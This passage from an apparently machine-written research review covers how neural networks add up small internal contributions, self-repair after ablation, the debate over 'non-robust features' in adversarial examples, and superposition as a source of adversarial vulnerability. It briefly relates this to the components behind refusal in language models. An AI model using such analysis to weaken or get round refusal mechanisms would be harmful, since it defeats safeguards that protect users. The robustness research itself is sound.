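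Researchers built separate test sets for exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text, for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They then scrambled the model's representation of the subject and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most. For heuristics, no position was decisive. When they pooled equal parts of recall, heuristics and guesswork, the average looked like exact recall, although two thirds of the prompts tested heuristics or guesswork.

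Blocking attention to the subject showed the same pattern, lowering the probability of the model's answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text. A list of contributions averaged across prompts could therefore describe a process that the model uses for few of them. This also affects the evidence on self-repair below, because McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from the same collection.

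### Arithmetic as thousands of small rules

The best evidence for many small contributions comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons, the units inside MLP layers, in four open models. When Llama 3 8B is given "226 − 68 =", many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and the model doesn't carry digits as a person would. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each of these neurons raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest.

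About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, 1.5% of those layers' neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to a recognisable rule. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on prompts where that rule applied, and fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer.

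The model's errors are also consistent with it adding up contributions. Prompts it got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer, so the outcome depended on the size of the total rather than the number of neurons.

This nearly fits the additive account, because there are many contributions, each is weak, and they respond to different patterns. But they are not fully separate, because only a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the position where these neurons act. A fault in one of those heads could change thousands of contributions at once. The rules are also a special case, because a rule about even numbers and a rule about results near 160 can be triggered separately, which may not be true of two rules about harmful requests.

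### Later components compensate for earlier ones

The contributions are not always independent, so removing one can change the logit by less than its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with that layer's output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, and some MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the loss. The model showed this self-repair even though it had been trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

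Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, across several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping.

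One cause is erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer has anything to subtract. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons account for much of this, and that the neurons differ between prompts. Another possible cause is backup heads, which do an earlier head's job only if that head hasn't done it.

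A backup head that compensates for a missing one does not necessarily protect the model against an adversarial input. If both heads respond to the same signal in the text, an attacker who hides that signal disables both. Removing a component tests how well the model tolerates internal damage, but not how well it handles an altered prompt.

### Normalisation and attention

Some self-repair requires no reaction from any later component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Write $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for the divisor before and after the removal, $z$ for the original logit and $c$ for the head's contribution. If the replacement output contributes nothing and no other component changes, the logit changes by

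$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z \;-\; \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, c.$$

With a logit of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, this gives $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough guide.

This final rescaling matters less for adversarial failures than for measurement. It multiplies the winner's and the rival's logits by the same positive number, so, fixed biases aside, it can change the size of the margin between them but not its sign. Normalisation inside the network is a bigger problem for the additive account, because each layer rescales the stream before using it. A change in one contribution therefore alters how strongly later components respond to all the others.

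Attention also makes the contributions depend on each other. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so when some text gets more attention, the rest of the prompt gets less. The weights also depend on the question. In Pythia-2.8B, one subject head attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city, although Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of clear cases like this.

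The separation between subject and relation was weaker in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One of its relation heads attended only to the words "plays the sport of", yet promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, because earlier components had copied information about the athlete into those words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked that route, the head promoted the same set of sports for everyone. If larger models mix their sources more, the independence found in small models may not hold in them.

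More recent evidence also points to interaction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream during ordinary use, with nothing removed. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. At −0.2, the sum of two equally long outputs is about 11% shorter than if they were unrelated, so most of what a layer writes remains.

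The reversal was selective. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in a layer's output almost completely and reinforced others. Scaling up the earlier layer's output made the reversal stronger, which shows that the next layer was reacting to it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

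They found no such pattern in GPT-2, the main model in the study by Ortu and colleagues, and they did not test Pythia. Much of the earlier evidence for simple addition may therefore come from models that are unusually easy to decompose. The corrections were strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. The arithmetic neurons are in the second half of Llama 3 8B, so the two findings only partly overlap.

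### Why a list of contributions does not give the leverage

Suppose ten components each contribute 0.5 to a margin of 5, and an attack disables one of them. If the components are independent, the margin falls by 0.5. If later components restore 70% of the loss, it falls by 0.15. If the other nine depend on the disabled one, it falls by the full 5. Direct logit attribution lists the same ten contributions in all three cases, so it doesn't show how far the margin would fall. The same uncertainty applies to the components behind refusal, since some may be backups for others.

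A simple count is also misleading when contributions cancel. If one layer adds 2 to a logit and the next subtracts 2, the two large contributions have no net effect on the output. Counting them separately would exaggerate both how many parts contribute to the decision and how much an attacker could change the output by influencing them.

Changing several components together is more informative. Nikankin and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of neurons whose rules matched a prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules, and in Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring it near zero. But accuracy depends only on whether the right answer still scores highest, so it can't show whether the neurons' effects on the margin add up.

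## Are the small contributions real patterns in the data?

A person can name the patterns behind Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, such as an even first number, but the changes that fool an image classifier look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these changes alter patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. Researchers had mostly treated a classifier's sensitivity to such changes as a flaw that better training might remove. But training only for accuracy doesn't favor a visible tail over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. If the paper is right, an attacker shifts some of the same contributions that make the classifier accurate on ordinary images.

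### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$:

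$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$, because the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose a feature's correlation with the label is 0.3, and the attacker can shift its value by 0.5 in either direction. The feature helps on ordinary images, but its correlation falls to −0.2 under attack. A feature with a correlation of 0.9 would still have a correlation of 0.4 under the same attack.

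The classifier in this framework is a weighted sum of features,

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big),$$

and standard training rewards a feature only for being useful. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations just before the final layer as the features, since the final layer adds them up. They based the framework loosely on the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, but their definitions don't require non-robust features to be weak or numerous.

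### Removing the non-robust features

The first experiment tested whether standard training produces a robust classifier when only robust features predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used a robust (adversarially trained) network to build new training images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a second image at random and changed its pixels until the robust network's final activations nearly matched those for the first image. They then gave the changed image the first image's label. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should therefore come from the second image, which is unrelated to the label.

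They trained a new network on these images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on attacked ones. Each attack could change an image only by a limited distance, measured in a straight line between the original and changed images as lists of 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about two brightness steps out of 255.

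| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered by a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images made a standard network far more robust, so the vulnerability must depend partly on the data. But the network remained much less robust than the one that served as the filter, and later tests found a larger gap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger suite of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and accuracy fell to about 12%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the experiment and measured 42% accuracy at 3/255, compared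 with 4% for a standard network. At 8/255, accuracy was 2%, compared with 62% for the adversarially trained network.

Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. When they used the new network as a filter, the images it produced resembled those from a standard network much more than those from a robust one. Through standard training, the new network had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. The original filter therefore doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the second one.

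### Learning from labels that look wrong

For the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They picked a new class for each photograph and changed its pixels, within a small limit, so that a standard network would assign it to that class. They labelled each changed photograph with its new class and trained a new network on these images alone. In one version they picked the new classes at random, and in the other they moved each class to the next one on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and birds were labelled "cat". They tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with its animal classes merged into nine groups.

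| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. When the labels move by one class, a network that relies on visible content should do even worse, because every visible cat in the training set is labeled "deer". To classify ordinary cats correctly, the network must have learned about cats from altered photographs of birds labeled "cat", where the only trace of a cat is the perturbation. This helps on the test only if ordinary photographs of cats contain that trace too. So the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the label in unaltered images.

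The sum of 10,000 weak features shows how this can happen, because the attack made the weak features match those of a genuine example of the other class. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) goes further, showing that on a similar artificial task a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy even if an attacker has altered the training data so strongly that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled. That result does not extend to CIFAR-10, so the case for photographs rests on the experiments.

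Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which an adversarially trained network guided the changes. Small changes barely affect the patterns that such a network uses, so the altered images should teach a new network nothing useful about the new classes. A new network trained on these images with the moved labels scored 5.8% on the correct test labels. It scored 65.5% when they moved the test labels by one class as well, so it had learned to recognize the visible content but give it the wrong label. The network trained on the altered images from the original experiment scored 43.7% and 16.2% on the same two tests.

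The version with random labels is harder to interpret. An attack towards "cat" can slightly strengthen visible cat-like patterns, and because random labels leave those patterns otherwise uninformative, a network can learn from even a small increase. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A model trained on only these features reached 23.5% accuracy using the randomly labelled images and 6.8% using those with moved labels. The 43.7% result from moved labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random labels. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two previously sceptical researchers independently reproduced the experiment with moved labels.

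### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples for which the second experiment fails. An ordinary attack that makes a network label a dog as a plane may make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks use the same cue, so the attack often works on them too. To exclude such shared cues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and chose changes that fooled the target network while the other ten still favoured the correct label.

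Both kinds of attack fooled the target network at least 98% of the time, but only the ordinary ones often fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with moved labels:

| Attack used to alter the images | Fools a new network | Correct test labels | Moved test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 8/255 per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8/255 per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
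| Ordinary, length up to 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length up to 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how a network trained on the altered images scored on ordinary test images. The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and almost nothing else. A perturbation can therefore fool a network without containing any pattern that helps classify ordinary photographs.

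The first row also qualifies the original result. Ilyas and colleagues stressed that their network relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. Nakkiran found the opposite, even for ordinary attacks, when the change to each pixel was limited. The 23.7% still shows that the perturbations carried useful patterns, but whether a network relies more on them than on the visible ones depends on the attack and the training set-up.

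A second example by Nakkiran has only one real pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it also fitted almost all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its classification of nearly every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability here came from memorising the wrong labels, and the data had no faint patterns to exploit.

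In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such flaws exist but denied ever having claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing the flaws would not be enough, because a network without them could still rely on brittle patterns. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful patterns and attacks that work on several networks. In the original paper, network designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often by attacks on the first network, and Nakkiran's images fit the same trend.

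This settles most of the dispute, but one of Nakkiran's objections still holds. For every robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real images and differs only on altered ones. So every dataset has useful, non-robust features under the formal definition. The definition alone can't show that CIFAR-10 is unusual, so the hypothesis depends on the experiments.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) questions what learning from wrong labels proves. Wallace briefly trained a network, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A new network trained only on the 18,768 mislabeled images reached 49.7% test accuracy, although the images were unaltered. Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on what the first network had learned. If it labels a horse on grass a "frog", for example, the new network can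 learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since what the first network passes on helps only if it predicts real labels. They added that Nakkiran's labels also matched the target network's answers, yet the new network learned nothing useful from them. Their reply is convincing on this point, but Wallace's experiment does show that learning from wrong labels is not in itself a sign of brittle patterns. The evidence for brittleness is the small size of the perturbations in the original experiment.

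### How common is each kind?

To tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and measured how far each attack moved the copies' average prediction. They divided this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which the researchers call a bug, and a score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class.

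Among successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the share with a score below 0.1 fell as the perturbation budget grew, from 64% at 1/255 per pixel to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Ordinary attacks therefore often exploit quirks when the changes are very small, but at 8/255 nearly all of them shift patterns that the copies also use.

The score relies on the assumption that whatever the copies share comes from the data. Networks of the same design could also share a flaw, which the score would count as a pattern. Two other results make this less worrying. Crawford and colleagues trained networks on attacked images with moved labels, and the networks reached 33.4% accuracy with images from ordinary attacks and 7.8% with images from Nakkiran's method. Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images at random. Images from ordinary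 attacks kept their false label 95% of the time. Those from Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time, and the network usually went back to the correct label.

The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights hardly affect its performance, cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. But it didn't make the shared patterns harder to shift. The average length of change needed to shift them was 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

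### Can other kinds of training use the patterns?

Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised training, in which every image comes with a label. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly.
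- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

They used each method to train networks on images with only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 under supervised training and 0.07 under contrastive learning.

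The same divide appeared when Li and colleagues took non-robust features from a contrastive network. These gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning but 19% under supervised training. Attacks also worked well across supervised networks with different designs, but poorly across networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The divide was only partial, since a simpler version of the attack on the contrastive network lowered accuracy on the classification task to 33%, compared with 70% under the standard version. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

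The original hypothesis requires only that a pattern correlate with the label, so this test is stricter. A network that fills in missing patches gains little from representing a pattern that barely changes the pixels, even if the pattern predicts the label well. The results show that the contributions an attacker can use depend on the training method as well as the data, but they don't show that the correlation is an illusion.

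### Many weak patterns or a few strong ones?

The experiments with wrong labels would come out the same way whether the perturbations carried thousands of patterns or only one. Ilyas and colleagues mention theoretical constructions in which every image contains a faint added signal that encodes the correct label. A classifier could reach perfect accuracy from that signal alone, and an attacker could change its answer by reversing the signal. The signal would be a useful, non-robust feature, but the additive account would not apply because the classifier's answer would depend on one strong contribution.

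Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the most direct evidence that the patterns may be many and weak. Goh looked at linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. A linear feature measures an image along one direction in pixel space. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the data along that direction, and the attacker can make a change of length $\epsilon$, then

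$$\text{usefulness under attack} = \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \frac{\epsilon}{s}.$$

A feature is brittle if ordinary images vary little along its direction. Goh split the data into uncorrelated directions and found none that was both clearly useful and brittle. The fine-grained directions were brittle but individually almost useless. Adding many of them together, each with the sign that favours the correct label, produced a feature that was both useful and brittle.

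The reason is the same as for the sum of 10,000 weak features. If 400 uncorrelated directions with the same $s$ each have a correlation of 0.02 with the label, their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of $0.02\sqrt{400} = 0.4$. The attacker's shift is still $\epsilon/s$, so a shift of 0.5 lowers the correlation to −0.1. This is very close to the additive account, but it concerns linear features for two classes and doesn't show that a deep network combines patterns the same way.

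Goh also found a less interesting way to satisfy the definition, by mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that such mixtures can't explain the result with moved labels, because an attack would reverse only the useless part. The new network would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

Other evidence suggests that relatively few directions matter. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on adversarial robustness, the smallest changes that fool a network on different images are low-rank, meaning they are mostly combinations of a limited number of directions. Some single perturbations also fool a network on many images. But a change along one direction in pixel space can alter thousands of contributions inside a network, so the number of contributions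 involved may still be large.

The additive account can hold even if some of the contributions aren't real patterns, because an attacker can also add up small quirks of one network. Nakkiran's examples alone are therefore not evidence against it. A finding by Crawford and colleagues is a more serious problem. They found bugs where the network's output changes sharply and unevenly with the input, and the effects of several small changes are less likely to add up there. Ilyas and colleagues also doubted that near-linearity is a sufficient explanation, because less linear classifiers had not proved more robust.

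The patterns may not be separate either. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) hypothesize that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than to meaningless traces in the dataset. Crawford and colleagues similarly interpret their own results as a sign that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones. An attack on the whiskers would then reduce the contributions of both the whisker feature and any feature for the whole face, because both respond to the whiskers. The experiments with wrong labels can't detect this overlap, because each perturbation changes all the patterns at once.

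## Do the contributions come from features that share directions?

Features can share directions inside a network even if they are unrelated in the world. If an attacker can use that overlap, some of the small contributions to a wrong answer may come from features that don't predict the answer.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must overlap, because a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that this is common. ResNet-18, a standard image network, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

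### How overlap affects the reading of a feature

Suppose the activations are a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and each direction $v_i$ has length 1. To read feature $j$, a later layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The remaining terms are interference from all the other features, where each feature's strength is weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$.

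Suppose a target feature is absent from the input, and 200 other features each overlap with it by 0.05. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each adds 0.005 to the target's reading, and together they add $200 \times 0.005 = 1.0$. If the signs of the overlaps are random and the attacker ignores them, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is $0.005 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. An attacker who knows the signs can restore the total to 1.0 by raising the features with positive overlap and lowering the others. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

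Ordinary inputs cause little interference because most features are absent from any one of them. If five of the 200 features are present at strength 1 and the signs are random, the typical interference is about 0.11. A network can remove this interference by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example with two features in a single dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rarely present.

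The threshold also affects whether the contributions add. With a threshold of 0.3, the first 60 of the attacker's 200 changes do nothing, and each of the remaining 140 adds 0.005, for a total of 0.7. Any one change made alone also does nothing, so testing the changes one at a time would miss their combined effect.

Whether interference adds more than raising the target directly depends on the perturbation budget. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, raising the target directly adds 0.1, a tenth of what interference adds. But the 200 changes have a combined length of 1.41, and if the budget limits only that length, the attacker could add 1.41 by raising the target alone, or 1.73 with the best mixture of the two. Interference is still useful in that case, because raising the target directly may put the real feature into the input, and then the network's answer would no longer be a mistake.

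Superposition doesn't guarantee that the overlaps are small. If $n$ directions spread as evenly as possible over $m$ dimensions, the typical size of an overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m\,(n-1)}}.$$

This overlap is 0.63 for six features in two dimensions and 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. For Llama 3 8B's tokens it would be about 0.015, though related words probably have directions that overlap more. Attacks on a very narrow layer can therefore work through a few large overlaps, while one would expect attacks on wide layers to work through thousands of small ones.

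### Toy models: more crowding, more vulnerability

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports an early test of the link between superposition and adversarial examples. The model receives a list of feature values, compresses it into fewer numbers with a matrix $W$, and tries to rebuild the list with the same matrix, a threshold and a cut-off at zero. The first row of $W^T W$ shows how much each input feature affects the model's reconstruction of the first. That row is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$ without superposition and roughly $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$ with it, and an attacker can use every nonzero entry.

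The researchers controlled superposition through sparsity, the share of feature values that are zero. The sparser the features, the more of them the model packs into each dimension. They limited each attack's length to 10% of the average input's length. Ordinary gradient-based attacks worked poorly because most outputs were stuck at zero, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

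If $n$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the squared entries in a row of $W^T W$ add up to at least $n/m$ on average, however the directions are arranged. Before the threshold and cut-off are applied, an attacker who can change the input by a fixed length can therefore cause at least $n/m$ times as much squared error in a typical feature as without superposition. Training on more data wouldn't help, because superposition is the best solution for this model even with unlimited sparse data. With Nakkiran's black and white images, by contrast, the vulnerability came from memorising wrong labels.

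The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it. One objection is that sparsity affects how many features a model learns, as well as how much they overlap. More features give an attacker more to use, so overlap and vulnerability could rise together even if overlap were not the cause.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in both directions, using models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They first varied sparsity and found, as before, that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. They then held sparsity fixed and trained models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models were less vulnerable than ordinary models and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they examined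 closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. This is possibly because raising one feature pushes the other's reading below zero, and the model sets negative readings to zero. Robust models were also often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

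*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which features adversarial training removes. It used the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, even at the two levels where standard training kept all 100. This links superposition to the work on non-robust features, but the set-up made the result very likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. The attack's length was a tenth of the average input's, or about 1 by a rough calculation, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could completely overwrite any weak feature, so there was little benefit in keeping it.

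### Does adversarial training reduce superposition in real networks?

Researchers working with real networks don't know the true features, so they can't count them directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a long list of candidates. Superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild, because there are more features to find and they overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four versions of ResNet-18, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against attacks of increasing strength. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

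Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another cause. But a robust network's activations may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to test the reverse by changing superposition in a real network and seeing whether robustness followed.

Their autoencoders did give some support to the idea that attacks shift many features. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 features on average, and an image altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A single-step attack raised the average only to 128. The autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so some of the extra features may have activated only because the attacked images were unfamiliar.

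Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the activity is spread over the features. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If four features have equal shares of the activity, $F = 4$. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

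In small networks, adversarial training increased the number of features up to twofold when there were two classes to tell apart, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose to as much as four times the original in the deepest layers. The increase in the deepest layers disappeared when Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide.

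Bereska and colleagues concluded that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and one without it becomes robust by dropping them. This might explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only a reduction, because their ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes. But the two studies used different measures, and Bereska and colleagues warn that theirs depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is better for comparisons than for absolute counts. It also counts features without measuring how their directions overlap, so a network could gain features and still arrange them so that the overlap does less harm. Even so, the result rules out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

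### Calculating the best attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific claim, that the arrangement of the features determines which attack works. They used a toy classifier whose inputs are pieces of evidence for $k$ classes. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the inputs into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and scores each class by $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. Because the correct class can be found by adding up the evidence, the researchers could check after every attack that it had not changed.

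Suppose the correct class is $s$ and the attacker wants class $t$. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the rival's score relative to the correct one by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\,\delta.$$

For a fixed length of change, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^T (w_t - w_s)$. If input $i$ has direction $v_i$ in the compressed space, the attacker should therefore change it in proportion to

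$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

So the best attack also changes the evidence for a third class whenever that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the directions of $s$ and $t$. The true class stays the same as long as $s$ still has the most evidence, but the changes to unrelated classes help $t$ win.

A standard algorithm found attacks very close to the optimum calculated from this formula. Their cosine similarity with it was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in ten, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This shows that the attacks are predictable, but the formula gives the best direction in any linear model, with or without superposition. Removing the overlap gave better evidence that it causes the vulnerability. When Stevinson and colleagues used as many dimensions as classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

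An independent replication in 2026 confirmed the main toy-model results. The match with the formula was even closer, at 1.00 in all three cases, probably because the replicators let the algorithm keep improving each attack after the answer had flipped. As a stricter baseline, they used random directions that happened to cause a wrong answer. These had a similarity to the optimum of 0.64 for six classes, 0.43 for 30 and 0.21 for 90. Any successful attack in a small model has to resemble the optimum somewhat, so the original comparison with arbitrary random directions made the match look more surprising than it was.

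Both teams measured robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack:

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

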